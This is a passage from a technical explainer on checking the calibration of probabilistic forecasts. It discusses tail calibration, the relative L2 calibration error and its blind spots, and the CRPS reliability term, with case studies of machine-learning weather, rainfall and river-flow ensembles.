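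Neither condition is enough alone. If a forecaster doubles the correct probability of every value above t, the z values are still uniform, and the error shows up only in the occurrence ratio. Another forecaster might predict a long tail on some days and a short one on others, in the right proportions but on the wrong days. The occurrence ratio is then 1, but the most extreme outcomes tend to be much larger than those days' forecasts implied.

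Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration, as Allen and colleagues show with one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They fitted logistic and generalised extreme value distributions to ECMWF's 51-member ensemble. Both were much better calibrated overall than the raw ensemble. But above 5, 10 and 15 mm (roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of rainfall), the logistic forecasts had tails that were too light. The extreme-value forecasts were much better calibrated there, even though their average CRPS was about 1% worse.

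The tests gave some evidence against the extreme-value forecasts. The p-value for severity was below 0.01 at 5 mm, 0.01 at 10 mm and 0.83 at 15 mm, while the p-value for occurrence fell from 0.59 at 5 mm to 0.04 at 15 mm. The tests assume independent cases, but one storm can affect many stations, so the small p-values overstate the evidence against the forecasts. The severity p-value of 0.83 is weak evidence in their favour, because only about one outcome in 200 exceeds 15 mm.

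### Recalibrating separately for each range of outcomes

In *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, published in October 2026, Wessel and Allen use these two conditions to correct forecasts as well as check them. They divide the possible outcomes into ranges, such as negative and positive prices. Within each range, they relabel the forecast probabilities using past z values for that range, then rescale the range's total probability so that its average matches the observed frequency. Joining the pieces gives a continuous distribution function that satisfies both conditions in every range, at least on the data used to fit it.

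They tested the method on hourly German electricity prices for 2019 and 2020, forecast a day ahead by a neural network. Prices below zero are rare but important, and they occurred in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. The table gives the sum of squared residuals at ten levels for all prices and for the z values of negative prices, along with the CRPS in euros per megawatt-hour:

| Forecast | All prices | Negative prices | CRPS |
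|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 2.65 |
| Relabelled with one curve for all prices | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 2.67 |
| Relabelled separately for each range | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 2.70 |

The original forecasts looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, and relabelling them with a single curve didn't correct the forecasts of negative prices. The network forecast negative prices about as often as they occurred, but the values it forecast were too far below zero. Separate relabelling corrected most of this error, but its CRPS was about 2% higher. A more complex method designed for auto-calibration increased the error for negative prices to 0.129.

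The corrections are fitted to few cases. Wessel and Allen refitted them each week to the previous 182 days, which would contain only about 150 hours of negative prices even at the 2020 rate of 3.4%. On standard regression datasets, separate relabelling gave the best calibration within the chosen ranges but slightly worse overall calibration than a single curve. Applying the single curve afterwards gave the best overall calibration of all the methods, with only a small loss of calibration within the ranges.

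Both conditions still pool cases within each range. A forecaster who gave negative prices a 1.9% chance every hour would pass the occurrence condition if prices were negative in 1.9% of hours. Checking whether prices fall below zero in 30% of the hours when the forecast probability is 30% requires a reliability diagram for that event.

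## What does the relative L2 calibration error measure, and what does it hide?

A calibration curve gives a residual for every nominal level, but people comparing several forecasting systems usually want one number per system. The relative L2 calibration error is one such number, calculated by dividing the typical size of the residuals by the typical height of the 1:1 line. A curve exactly on the line scores zero. The score depends on choices that differ from paper to paper, and systems with opposite faults can have the same score.

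### How to calculate it

Let G(p) be the observed frequency at nominal level p. For a grid of levels p₁, …, p_J,

E = √[Σⱼ (G(pⱼ) − pⱼ)²] / √[Σⱼ pⱼ²]

The numerator and denominator are both L2 norms (square roots of sums of squares). In the earlier example with ten PIT values, the residuals were +0.10, +0.05, 0, −0.15 and −0.20 at levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The squared residuals add up to 0.075 and the squared levels to 1.695, so E = √(0.075/1.695) ≈ 21%.

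On a fine grid from 0 to 1, the sums become integrals. The integral of p² is 1/3, so the norm of the 1:1 line is 1/√3, or 0.577, and

E = √3 × root-mean-square residual

This version needs no grid. If u₁, …, uₙ are the PIT values in order of size, then

E² = 1/(4n²) + (3/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − (2i − 1)/(2n))²

For the ten PIT values this gives 18.6%, slightly less than the five levels gave.

The score reaches its maximum of 100% when every outcome falls above (or below) the whole forecast distribution. A forecaster who always issues a single value with no spread scores 50% if half the outcomes fall on each side of it. Small errors in normal forecasts score roughly in proportion to their size. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations gives about 5%, and a spread that is 10% too large gives about 3%.

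### The choice of denominator

The relative L2 calibration error has no standard definition. The relative L2 error is a general way to compare two curves. *Accurate Density of States Estimation* (2026), which compares methods for estimating how a material's energy states are distributed, defines it as the norm of the difference between the curves divided by the norm of the reference curve. The division makes errors comparable between reference curves of different heights. In a calibration check, however, the reference curve is always the 1:1 line, so over the full interval the division only multiplies the root-mean-square residual by √3.

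Papers on fluid flow also report relative L2 errors that don't measure calibration. *FlowReconBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing flows from a few sensors, uses the term for the difference between the reconstructed field and the true one. It scales its data so that always predicting the training average scores 1. This error measures accuracy, so a method can do well on it even if its uncertainty is badly calibrated.

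The score also depends on the grid. Forecasts with half the right spread score 19.7% on the full interval and 19.9% on the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Adding level 1, where the residual is always zero, lowers the score to 17.1%.

The effect is much larger if the grid covers only one tail. Suppose the residual is one percentage point at every level checked. The score is 16% on the levels 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.10, because the 1:1 line is low there, and 1.1% on the levels 0.90, 0.91, …, 0.99. The same error therefore scores about 15 times lower in the upper tail.

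Dividing by the norm of the observed frequencies instead of the nominal levels makes the score asymmetric. Forecasts centred half a standard deviation too high score 21%, while forecasts centred equally far too low score 33%. Both score 25.8% when the norm of the nominal levels is used. Dividing by the norm of the observed frequencies also leaves the score undefined if no outcome falls at or below any of the quantiles checked, because the denominator is then zero. Dividing each residual by its own observed frequency leaves the score undefined even more often, because a single zero frequency is enough. With 100 calibrated forecasts, there is a 37% chance that no outcome falls at or below the 0.01-quantile.

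### Related measures

The Cramér–von Mises statistic, which statisticians use to test whether a sample follows a given distribution, contains the same information. For PIT values it is

W² = n ∫ (G(p) − p)² dp

so E = √(3W²/n). W² grows with the number of cases if the forecasts are miscalibrated, while E settles at a fixed value. W² is therefore suited to testing whether there is an error, and E to describing its size.

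Kuleshov and colleagues introduced a calibration error in 2018 that machine-learning researchers often use:

cal = Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − G(pⱼ))²

The calibration error cal is a weighted sum of squared gaps between the levels and the observed frequencies, with no square root or denominator. If all the weights are 1, it grows with the number of levels, so readers can't directly compare results from papers that use different grids. They can first convert each result to a relative L2 error, E = √(cal/Σpⱼ²). The electricity price forecasts in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* had cal values of 0.0009 for all prices and 0.0611 for negative prices, on ten levels whose squares add up to 3.85. These correspond to relative L2 errors of 1.5% and 12.6%. Separate relabelling reduced the relative error for negative prices to 3.6%.

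The weights can also hide miscalibration. According to *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), Kuleshov and colleagues suggest weighting each level by the fraction of points in its interval. If that fraction is the observed frequency G(p), levels with few outcomes get little weight. Forecasts so low that every outcome falls above all their quantiles would then get a perfect score of zero.

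The turbulence paper also uses the miscalibration area, the area between the calibration curve and the 1:1 line. This area is the average absolute residual, so it gives large residuals less weight than the L2 versions do.

*Prequential posteriors* (2025) instead reports the median absolute difference between the observed and nominal coverage of central intervals at 100 equally spaced levels. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025), on the evaluation of weather forecasts, uses the same kind of measure, which it takes from Radev and colleagues (2020). It uses the median because outliers can distort a mean. A score of nearly 0.5 means complete miscalibration, with every interval missing the outcome except the one with 100% coverage.

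A median can miss errors that affect fewer than half the levels, however large they are. Interval coverage also misses some biases entirely. In the earlier example where the observed frequency at every level p is p², every central interval has exactly the right coverage, so the median measure is zero even though the relative L2 error is 32%.

The table gives the measures for normal forecasts with one fault each:

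| Measure | Spread half or double the right value | Centre too high by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute residual (miscalibration area) | 0.102 | 0.138 |
| Root-mean-square residual | 0.114 | 0.149 |
| Relative L2 calibration error | 19.7% | 25.8% |
| Largest residual | 0.161 | 0.197 |
| Sum of squared residuals at levels 0.1 to 1 | 0.113 (half) or 0.130 (double) | 0.221 |
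| Median error of central intervals | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The bias is worse than the wrong spread on every measure based on the calibration curve, but the wrong spread looks about five times worse on the median measure.

### Why opposite faults get the same score

Forecasts with half the right spread and forecasts with double the right spread have the same relative L2 error on the full interval. A short calculation shows why. If the outcomes follow N(0, 1) and the forecaster issues N(0, s²), the observed frequency is G(p) = Φ(s·Φ⁻¹(p)). Expanding the square gives three integrals:

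∫ (G − p)² dp = ∫ G² dp − 2 ∫ pG dp + ∫ p² dp

If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then Z = Φ⁻¹(p) follows N(0, 1), and the first integral is the average of Φ(sZ)². This is the probability that two more independent draws from N(0, 1), X₁ and X₂, both fall at or below sZ. In other words, X₁ − sZ and X₂ − sZ are both negative or zero. These two differences have correlation s²/(1 + s²), and the probability that two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ are both negative is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). The same argument gives the second integral, so

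∫ G² dp = 1/4 + arcsin(s²/(1 + s²))/(2π)

∫ pG dp = 3/8 − arcsin(1/(1 + s²))/(4π)

∫ p² dp = 1/3

and together

∫ (G − p)² dp = [arcsin(s²/(1 + s²)) + arcsin(1/(1 + s²))]/(2π) − 1/6

Replacing s with 1/s swaps the two arcsines and leaves the sum unchanged. For s = 2 and s = 1/2 the result is 0.01296. Its square root is 0.114, and multiplying by √3 gives 19.7%.

The tie doesn't depend on the normal distribution. For any level p, (G(p) − p)² is twice the integral of |q − p| for q between p and G(p). The squared error is therefore twice the integral of |q − p| over the region between the calibration curve and the 1:1 line. Reflecting the curve in the 1:1 line swaps p and q, which changes neither the region's area nor |q − p|. So any two mirror-image curves have the same L2 error, and it doesn't matter which axis shows the nominal level.

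The two scores are no longer exactly equal on a partial grid. On the levels 0.1 to 0.9, forecasts with half the right spread score 19.9% and forecasts with double the right spread score 21.3%, but the difference is too small for a reader to identify which fault is present. A bias can also produce about the same score. Forecasts with the right spread score 19.7% if they are centred 0.38 standard deviations too high or too low.

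### Opposite dispersion in the TORNADO comparison

Two methods with opposite faults got similar scores in a real comparison of forecasting methods, published in November 2026. *TORNADO* tested four machine-learning methods on Kolmogorov flow, a simulated turbulent fluid in two dimensions. Each method produced 16-member ensembles and forecast 20 steps ahead. The paper's calibration error is the root-mean-square residual over 50 levels, without a denominator, so multiplying it by about 1.7 gives the relative L2 error:

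| Method | Root-mean-square residual | Relative L2 error | Spread-skill ratio | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model (DDIM) | 0.095 | 16% | 0.533 | 63.2% |
| Stochastic interpolants | 0.106 | 18% | 1.921 | 99.0% |
| Flow matching | 0.203 | 35% | 0.225 | 28.4% |
| TORNADO | 0.039 | 7% | 0.765 | 80.0% |

The diffusion model and the stochastic interpolants have almost the same calibration error. But the diffusion model's ensembles have about half the spread needed to match their errors, and the interpolants' ensembles have almost twice the spread needed. A user who picked the diffusion model for its slightly lower calibration error would get 95% intervals that miss the outcome more than a third of the time.

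With each method's spread-skill ratio as s, the closed form gives root-mean-square residuals of 0.104, 0.108, 0.203 and 0.046, in the order of the table. At least in this pooled check, a wrong spread alone would therefore produce calibration errors close to most of these scores. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers switched off the random part of TORNADO's forecasts, and the ensemble's spread almost vanished. The calibration error was then 0.286, and the formula gives 0.289 for forecasts with no spread.

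### What perfect forecasts score

Perfectly calibrated forecasts rarely score zero. If the n cases are independent, the observed frequency at level p has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the average of p(1 − p) over all levels is 1/6. The average squared relative error is therefore 3 × 1/(6n) = 1/(2n), which gives a typical score of √(1/(2n)):

| Independent cases | Typical score of perfect forecasts | Score that perfect forecasts exceed 5% of the time |
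|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 37% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The last column comes from the Cramér–von Mises test, whose statistic W² exceeds 0.461 in about 5% of large calibrated samples. The ten-case example scored 18.6%, below the typical score for ten perfectly calibrated forecasts.

Correlation between cases raises these numbers. In the simulation by Pinson and colleagues, 400 correlated cases were equivalent to about 83 independent ones at level 0.5. If this held at every level, perfect forecasts would typically score 7.8% instead of 3.5%.

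For a given number of cases, the score at least doesn't change much as the grid becomes finer. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues point out that calibration errors based on bins vary a lot with the choice of bins, while cumulative errors don't require bins. The relative L2 error is cumulative because it compares distribution functions. A similar measure based on the PIT histogram would depend on the number of bins. With 100 independent cases and perfect forecasts, the bin counts typically deviate from their expected value by 30% for ten bins, 44% for 20 bins and 70% for 50 bins.

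Small ensembles raise the score for a different reason, which more cases can't fix. In a perfect ensemble of M members, the outcome falls at or below the k-th smallest member with probability k/(M + 1). If the analyst treats that member as the quantile at level p = k/M, the residual is

k/(M + 1) − k/M = −p/(M + 1)

Every residual is the same fraction of its nominal level, so the relative L2 error equals that fraction, which is 1/(M + 1) for an ensemble of M members. The error is 9.1% for ten members and 2.0% for 50. Treating the kth smallest member as the quantile at level k/(M + 1) removes it.

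The floor is smaller when the PIT values come from the ensemble's step function. A perfect ensemble of M members then has a root-mean-square residual of 1/√(6M(M + 1)) on a fine grid, which is 0.091 for 4 members, 0.025 for 16 and 0.006 for 64.

TORNADO's calibration error fell from about 0.11 to 0.045 as its ensemble grew from 4 to 64 members, with most of the improvement coming by 16 members. Much of that early improvement came from the falling floor. The stochastic interpolants' calibration error instead grew with ensemble size. Their ensembles were too wide, and small ensemble sizes had partly masked this.

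Other measures can also miss their ideal values when the ensemble is calibrated. In *FlowReconBench*, a calibrated ensemble of the size tested has a spread-error ratio of about 0.94 instead of 1 and a coverage of about 0.72 instead of 0.90. The formula for uncorrected ratios gives 0.94 for roughly eight members. A calibrated ensemble would therefore look overconfident if its coverage were compared with 0.90.

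### Errors that cancel

The score is calculated from a pooled curve, so it leaves out errors that cancel in that curve. Suppose a forecaster's distributions have half the right spread on half the days and double the right spread on the others. Each group of days scores 19.7% by itself, but all days together score 4.9%. The errors cancel more completely for Hamill's forecaster, who picks each day's forecast at random from three faulty ones. The three score 25.8%, 25.8% and 7.9% separately, but their pooled residuals never exceed 0.32 percentage points, so the pooled score is below 0.6%.

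Pooling groups cannot raise the score above the average of their separate scores, weighted by each group's share of the cases. This follows from the triangle inequality, by which the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. *TORNADO* gives an example from real weather data, where the diffusion model's calibration errors for four weather variables were 0.177, 0.124, 0.120 and 0.241. Their average is 0.165, but the error after pooling the variables was 0.154.

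Anyone reporting the error therefore has to state the order of averaging. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) defines three versions of an error based on absolute residuals. The pooled version averages the observed frequencies over all forecast horizons before comparing them with the nominal levels, so an excess at one horizon can offset a shortfall at another. The second calculates the error at each horizon and then averages the errors, and the third takes the error at the worst horizon. A fourth measure checks for errors within a single horizon by using isotonic regression to estimate how the observed frequency at each level changes with the value of the forecast quantile.

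Even for one place and one lead time, the relative L2 error can be zero for bad forecasts. In *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, an ensemble whose members had four times the correct long-run variance still had a flat rank histogram, so its relative L2 error would be close to zero.

### Tails

The L2 norm weights all parts of the probability scale equally, so the lowest 1% of levels contributes at most a small part of the total. Suppose outcomes fall at or below the forecast 0.01-quantile three times as often as they should, and the residual shrinks steadily from two percentage points at level 0.01 to zero at level 0.05 and stays zero above that. The relative L2 error is then 0.45%, and perfectly calibrated forecasts would typically have an error that large by chance with 25,000 independent cases.

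A low score for the whole distribution is therefore weak evidence that the extremes are well calibrated. Allen and colleagues examined two sets of rainfall forecasts that were well calibrated overall, but one had tails that were too light above 5 mm. Restricting the grid to high levels helps only partly, because the 1:1 line is close to 1 there, and dividing by this larger norm makes the relative error smaller. Converting the tail into its own PIT values and scoring those against a new 1:1 line avoids this problem, but the occurrence ratio then has to be reported separately.

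### Low scores without useful forecasts

The score doesn't measure sharpness. If the climate is stable, a climatological forecaster scores as well as an ideal one, and can score better. Suppose a forecaster builds one distribution from the 100 outcomes being forecast and uses it for all 100 cases. The PIT values are then exactly 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, and the relative L2 error is 1%. A forecaster who issued the correct distribution for each case would typically score 7.1%, because chance variation would make the PIT values less evenly spaced.

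Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) study this problem for yes-or-no events in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. They call a calibration measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. In one of their examples, each person has a true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 50% has an expected calibration error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who reports every true probability has an error of at least 1/3, because nearly all of those probabilities are different, so each forms a group of one case whose observed frequency is 0 or 1.

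They prove that replacing every probability with the average of those probabilities never raises the error on the existing measures they consider, whatever the outcomes. For many sets of outcomes, it lowers the error. Their own measure fixes this for yes-or-no events. It splits the forecasts into two groups at a random boundary, squares the total error in each group and averages over all boundaries. The expected score is the true calibration error plus a chance term that is the same for every forecaster, so nobody can lower it by misreporting. The relative L2 error also has a chance term, but that term depends on the forecasts.

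Forecasters can also lower the score by making forecasts worse. *TORNADO* reports an experiment that varied a setting controlling how smoothly the model represents flow fields internally. With the standard setting, the calibration error was 0.039, the mean squared error was 0.21 and the paper's measure of ensemble width was 0.43. With a setting 100 times larger, the calibration error was again 0.039, but the mean squared error was 2.07 and the width was 1.74. The wider ensembles compensated for a mean squared error about ten times as high.

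### Hersbach's reliability term

The CRPS penalises both miscalibration and lack of sharpness, and several methods split it into parts that measure each separately. The meteorologist Hans Hersbach published a widely used one for ensembles in 2000. It looks at the gap between each pair of neighbouring members. For the gap between the k-th and the (k + 1)-th smallest member, let gₖ be its average width over all cases. Let oₖ be the share of that total width that lies above the outcome. The forecast probability in the gap is pₖ = k/M, and

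CRPS = Σₖ gₖ(oₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ gₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

The first sum is the reliability term. The second is the potential CRPS, the score the ensemble would have if its probabilities were corrected to match the observed frequencies. Two extra gaps cover outcomes below the lowest member and above the highest. For these gaps, o is the share of outcomes below the lowest or highest member respectively, and Hersbach chooses g so that the two sums still add up to the CRPS.

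The reliability term is a weighted version of the squared L2 error. It weights each squared residual, (oₖ − pₖ)², by the width of the gap in the units of the variable, such as degrees. Gaps near the edge of an ensemble are usually wider, so errors there count for more than they do in the relative L2 error. Cases with wide gaps also count for more, which is why oₖ can differ from the ordinary observed frequency.

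The weights break the tie between forecasts that are too narrow and too wide. For a large ensemble from N(0, s²) and outcomes from N(0, 1), the reliability term is

[√(2(1 + s²)) − 1 − s]/√π

The table compares it with the relative L2 error, in units of the outcomes' standard deviation:

| Forecast | Relative L2 error | Reliability term | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0.564 |
| Half the right spread | 19.7% | 0.046 | 0.610 |
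| Double the right spread | 19.7% | 0.092 | 0.656 |
| Centre half a standard deviation off | 25.8% | 0.070 | 0.634 |

Doubling the spread raises the CRPS twice as much as halving it does, because the same residuals extend over a wider range of values. Of the three faults, the bias has the largest relative L2 error, but the doubled spread has a worse CRPS than the bias.

The reliability term isn't a complete test of calibration either. It is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of miscalibration, and it pools all cases before taking the differences. Walz (2024), in *Statistical methods for probabilistic forecasts of real-valued outcomes*, discusses the term alongside three older ways of splitting the CRPS and develops another based on isotonic regression. Like the version for yes-or-no events in the previous section, this new split has separate parts for miscalibration and for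 how well the forecasts distinguish different outcomes.

### What to report with the score

The direction of the errors is the easiest missing information to restore, by plotting the signed residuals next to the score. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) similarly plots observed minus nominal interval coverage against lead time. Signed errors are also useful for comparing time-series models.

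If there is no room for a plot, the mean and variance of the PIT values can show the direction of the miscalibration. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) defines a forecast as under-dispersed if the variance of its PIT values is above 1/12 and over-dispersed if it is below. The mean is needed too, because a bias also changes the variance. Forecasts centred half a standard deviation too high have a PIT variance of 0.075, which on its own would suggest slight over-dispersion, but their mean PIT value is 0.36 instead of 0.5.

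A baseline shows how much of the score is due to chance. The simplest way to get one is to simulate perfect forecasts many times, with the same number of cases, ensemble size and grid, and score each simulation. The simulations should also reproduce the dependence between cases, for instance with the method of Pinson and colleagues. A score of 8% is strong evidence of a fault if the baseline is 1%, but no evidence if the baseline is 7%. Reporting the grid and the denominator lets others convert the score to their own version.

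Judging whether a calibrated forecast is useful requires sharpness and the CRPS. Gneiting and colleagues hold that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. In the TORNADO comparison, flow matching had the narrowest 95% intervals, with an average width of 0.16, but they contained only 28% of the outcomes. The interpolants' intervals had an average width of 2.04, compared with 0.62 for TORNADO. The CRPS was 0.145 for TORNADO, 0.163 for flow matching, 0.188 for the diffusion model and 0.224 for the interpolants. Flow matching had the worst calibration error of the four but the second-best CRPS. Its mean forecasts were accurate, so recalibrating its ensembles might help more than replacing the model.

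## What have these checks found in recent forecasting models?

Machine-learning models can now produce an ensemble in minutes, and researchers have checked the calibration of many of them. On average, the best global weather models are close to calibrated. Ensembles for rainfall, rivers and general time series are often too narrow. Most models are also less well calibrated in some conditions than they are on average.

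### Weather models in 2024 and 2025

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, was the first machine-learning ensemble to outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using 50-member forecasts up to 15 days ahead, started throughout 2019. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Both ensembles had spread-skill ratios close to 1, though GenCast's was usually very slightly below. GenCast's rank histograms were mostly flat.

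The researchers also built a simpler ensemble from the same kind of neural network. It made a single best forecast for each 12-hour step, and its members differed only in the random noise added to their starting conditions. This ensemble was overconfident, with ratios well below 1 and U-shaped rank histograms. Even so, its CRPS matched or beat ECMWF's on 82% of the combinations, because the CRPS also rewards accuracy.

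The comparison used analyses, the best estimates of the actual weather, both to start the forecasts and to check them. Price and colleagues note that this doesn't reward an ensemble for representing uncertainty about the starting conditions. An ensemble whose members all start from the same analysis can therefore look calibrated even though its spread leaves out errors in that analysis.

*FourCastNet 3* achieved spread-skill ratios near 1 with 50-member forecasts although its developers had trained it with only 16 members, so its calibration did not depend on the ensemble size used in training. The developers also describe a fault that pointwise scores miss. Shuffling the members independently at every location would not change the local forecast distributions, and therefore would not change the CRPS, the spread-skill ratio or the rank histogram, but it would produce physically impossible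 weather maps. They therefore added a second term to the CRPS in training, which compares forecast and actual patterns at each spatial scale.

### A nine-member ensemble close to calibration

*Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI that simulates the atmosphere over periods from days to centuries. The team compared nine-member forecasts from 52 weekly start dates in 2020, a year kept out of the training data, with the ERA5 reconstruction. From day 3, the spread-skill ratio was within 4% of 1 for every variable the team checked. The rank histograms were close to flat, with slightly too many outcomes at the extreme ranks for temperature near the ground.

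The correction for ensemble size matters here, because with nine members it is about 5%, which is more than that 4% margin.

McGibbon and colleagues added a check based on the error of a single member. In a calibrated ensemble with variance σ², the expected squared error of one member is 2σ², compared with (1 + 1/M)σ² for the ensemble mean. The ratio of the two root-mean-square errors should therefore be

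√(2M/(M + 1))

which is 1.34 for nine members. The measured ratio five days ahead was between 1.33 and 1.35 for every variable.

With nine members, the histogram has only ten ranks, too few to test forecasts of rare events. It also pools lead times from one to ten days, so opposite errors at different lead times could cancel, though the ratios for each lead time would help reveal them.

Small changes to the model affected its calibration. A version with the same architecture and training score, but with six-hour steps instead of daily ones, was over-dispersed. This was strongest for the height of the 500 hPa surface, where the ratio was 1.15 on day 3 and 1.09 on day 5.

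### Why training on an ensemble score is not enough

The correct forecast distribution has the best expected CRPS, so one might expect training on the CRPS to produce calibrated forecasts. McGibbon and colleagues warn that calibration "is not automatic" for such a model. They retrained ACE2.5-ERA5 without one or other of two features:

| Version | Spread-skill ratio, early | Spread-skill ratio on day 15 |
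|---|---|---|
| Trained on the CRPS alone, without a term for spatial patterns | 0.89–0.93 on day 5 | 0.75–0.89 |
| Without the design that shrinks the network's largest components | 0.69–0.88 over days 1–5 | Within about 6% of 1 |

The first version became more overconfident as lead time increased, while the second became less overconfident. The second version would have passed a check on day 15 alone, even though its forecasts for the first five days were the worst of all.

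The second version had 800 million parameters instead of 46 million. McGibbon and colleagues think it probably overfitted, meaning that it followed the training data so closely that its spread was too small for its errors on new data. They did not test this explanation. Training covered at most three daily steps, so it did not directly reward calibration at longer lead times.

The paper also shows that researchers have no agreed threshold for calling an ensemble calibrated. It calls the CRPS-only version under-dispersed because its ratios on day 5 are 0.89–0.93, but elsewhere it calls all the retrained random versions well calibrated on that day.

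### Calibrated for weather but not for climate

ACE2.5-ERA5 can also simulate decades of climate when given observed sea surface temperatures. McGibbon and colleagues ran it from three start dates in January 1940 to the end of 2025 and compared each year's global mean temperature with ERA5's.

By the 2/(M + 1) rule, the real value should fall outside the range of a calibrated three-member ensemble in half of all years, so counting such years is a weak check on its own. The researchers instead counted how often each of the four ranks occurred, and estimated the chance variation by resampling blocks of five years. ERA5 was warmer than all three members too often. The model underestimated how much global temperature varies from year to year and missed unusually warm years in particular, so the researchers advise against reading the ensemble's spread as climate uncertainty.

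The model's earlier version also varied too little, but it mostly missed unusually cold years. The new model still varies too little, despite changes to the network's design.

### The same system on a grid and at weather stations

Most machine-learning weather models start from an analysis. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* tested a system that works directly from satellite, station, ship and balloon observations. Its 49 members come from seven random variations in how the system interprets the observations, each followed by seven random variations of the forecast. The researchers checked forecasts from 337 start dates in 2018 against ERA5 on a global grid, and against measurements at weather stations:

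| Check | Spread-skill ratio | Outcomes outside the ensemble (4% expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, day 1 | 1.03 | 3.1–5.5% |
| Grid, day 10 | 0.93 | 4.6–5.2% |
| Stations, temperature | 0.84–0.93 | 6–8% |

At the stations, wind speeds one day ahead were below every ensemble member in 6.6% of cases, compared with an expected 2%. The researchers attribute the shortage of spread to the system's last step, which converts gridded forecasts to station forecasts without adding random variation. Measurement errors at the stations would also lower the ratio.

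The grid and station results come from two differently tuned versions, because tuning for one target didn't help the other. Before the researchers tuned the whole system for station temperatures, the ratio at stations was only 0.69–0.81. The grid results alone are therefore of little use for judging the calibration of forecasts for a particular town.

Even the good results on the grid partly depended on errors that offset each other. The system's estimate of the starting conditions was too narrow, with a ratio of 0.60. A forecast step trained on starting conditions without random variation produced less spread at short lead times. This suggests that in the main version, extra spread from the forecast step made up for some of the missing uncertainty about the starting conditions during the first three days. The total spread was about right, but the ratio doesn't show how much came from each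 source.

ECMWF's ensemble had a worse ratio on the first day, 1.24 on average and 1.97 for temperature near the ground. These figures depend partly on the use of ERA5 as the reference. Using ECMWF's own analysis instead changed the results, most of all at short lead times. Even so, ECMWF's forecasts were better by CRPS, on which the end-to-end system was 71% worse one day ahead and 9–17% worse ten days ahead.

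### Rainfall three and four weeks ahead

Forecasts for the third and fourth weeks ahead are hard because the starting conditions have lost most of their influence and slower signals, such as sea surface temperature, are still weak. In *SimCast-S2S*, Dang and Mamalakis (2026) trained a model on 28 long climate simulations, adjusted it using ERA5, and tested its 100-member forecasts on rainfall from 2021 to 2025.

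Its PIT histograms were U-shaped for the whole globe, the tropics and the extratropics, as were those of ECMWF's operational forecasts at the same lead time. Both ensembles also had errors larger than their spread, which supports interpreting the U shape as a lack of spread. The spread was still informative, because cases with more spread had larger errors.

Which system was better depended on the check. By a chi-squared measure, ECMWF had the flatter histogram globally and outside the tropics, and SimCast-S2S had the flatter one in the tropics. But SimCast-S2S had a better CRPS relative to climatology in every season, inside and outside the tropics.

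Dang and Mamalakis warn that they compared raw SimCast-S2S output with ECMWF forecasts that may already include statistical corrections. Deserts also complicate the check because rainfall there is often zero or close to it, so the shape of a PIT histogram can depend on how the check handles ties.

### River flow

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten neural networks to predict daily river flow from rainfall, temperature and landscape features. They used 1980–2005 data from 269 river basins in western Canada for training and tested the networks on almost 880,000 basin-days from 2013–2022. The networks differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Hydrologists often treat the spread of such an ensemble's predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

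The main measure is an under-dispersion factor, which is the inverse of the spread-skill ratio, calculated after removing the average error of each group of cases. It should be 1 if the outcome behaves like an eleventh ensemble member. The factor was 2.1 in the lowest tenth of predicted flows and 4.3 in the highest, and it was above 1 in every basin.

A factor above 1 is unsurprising here. Each network learned to give a single best guess, so differences between the networks show only how much the result depends on random choices in training. The spread doesn't include errors that all ten share, such as those caused by wrong rainfall data, or the unpredictable part of river flow. Gallant and Wilson therefore put more weight on the growth of the factor than on its size.

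They also grouped the days by observed flow, using thresholds from the 1980–2005 record:

| Observed flow | Factor | Basin-days |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 5.7 | 100,974 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 10.4 | 13,295 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 14.4 | 2,023 |
| Above the historical maximum | 17.9 | 603 |

These figures need more caution because grouping by outcome can make even perfect forecasts look faulty. Days are in the top groups partly because the networks underpredicted their flows. The average error was 1.30 mm per day and the factor was 5.8 in the highest tenth of observed flows, compared with 0.25 mm per day and 4.3 in the highest tenth of predicted flows. Grouping by outcome doesn't always raise the factor. In the earlier simulation with normal distributions, perfect forecasts would have a factor of 0.76 in the highest tenth of outcomes. The true factor for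 record floods is therefore uncertain, and measurements of such flows are also less reliable. But the rise with predicted flow doesn't depend on grouping by outcome.

The same ensemble was good at identifying the predictions with the largest errors. When Gallant and Wilson removed the 10% of days with the largest spread, the root-mean-square error of the remaining days fell to 29% of its original value. Removing the 10% with the largest actual errors would have reduced it to 14%. Removing the 10% with the highest predicted flow reduced it to 35%, so much of the ensemble's success came from the tendency of high flows to have large errors.

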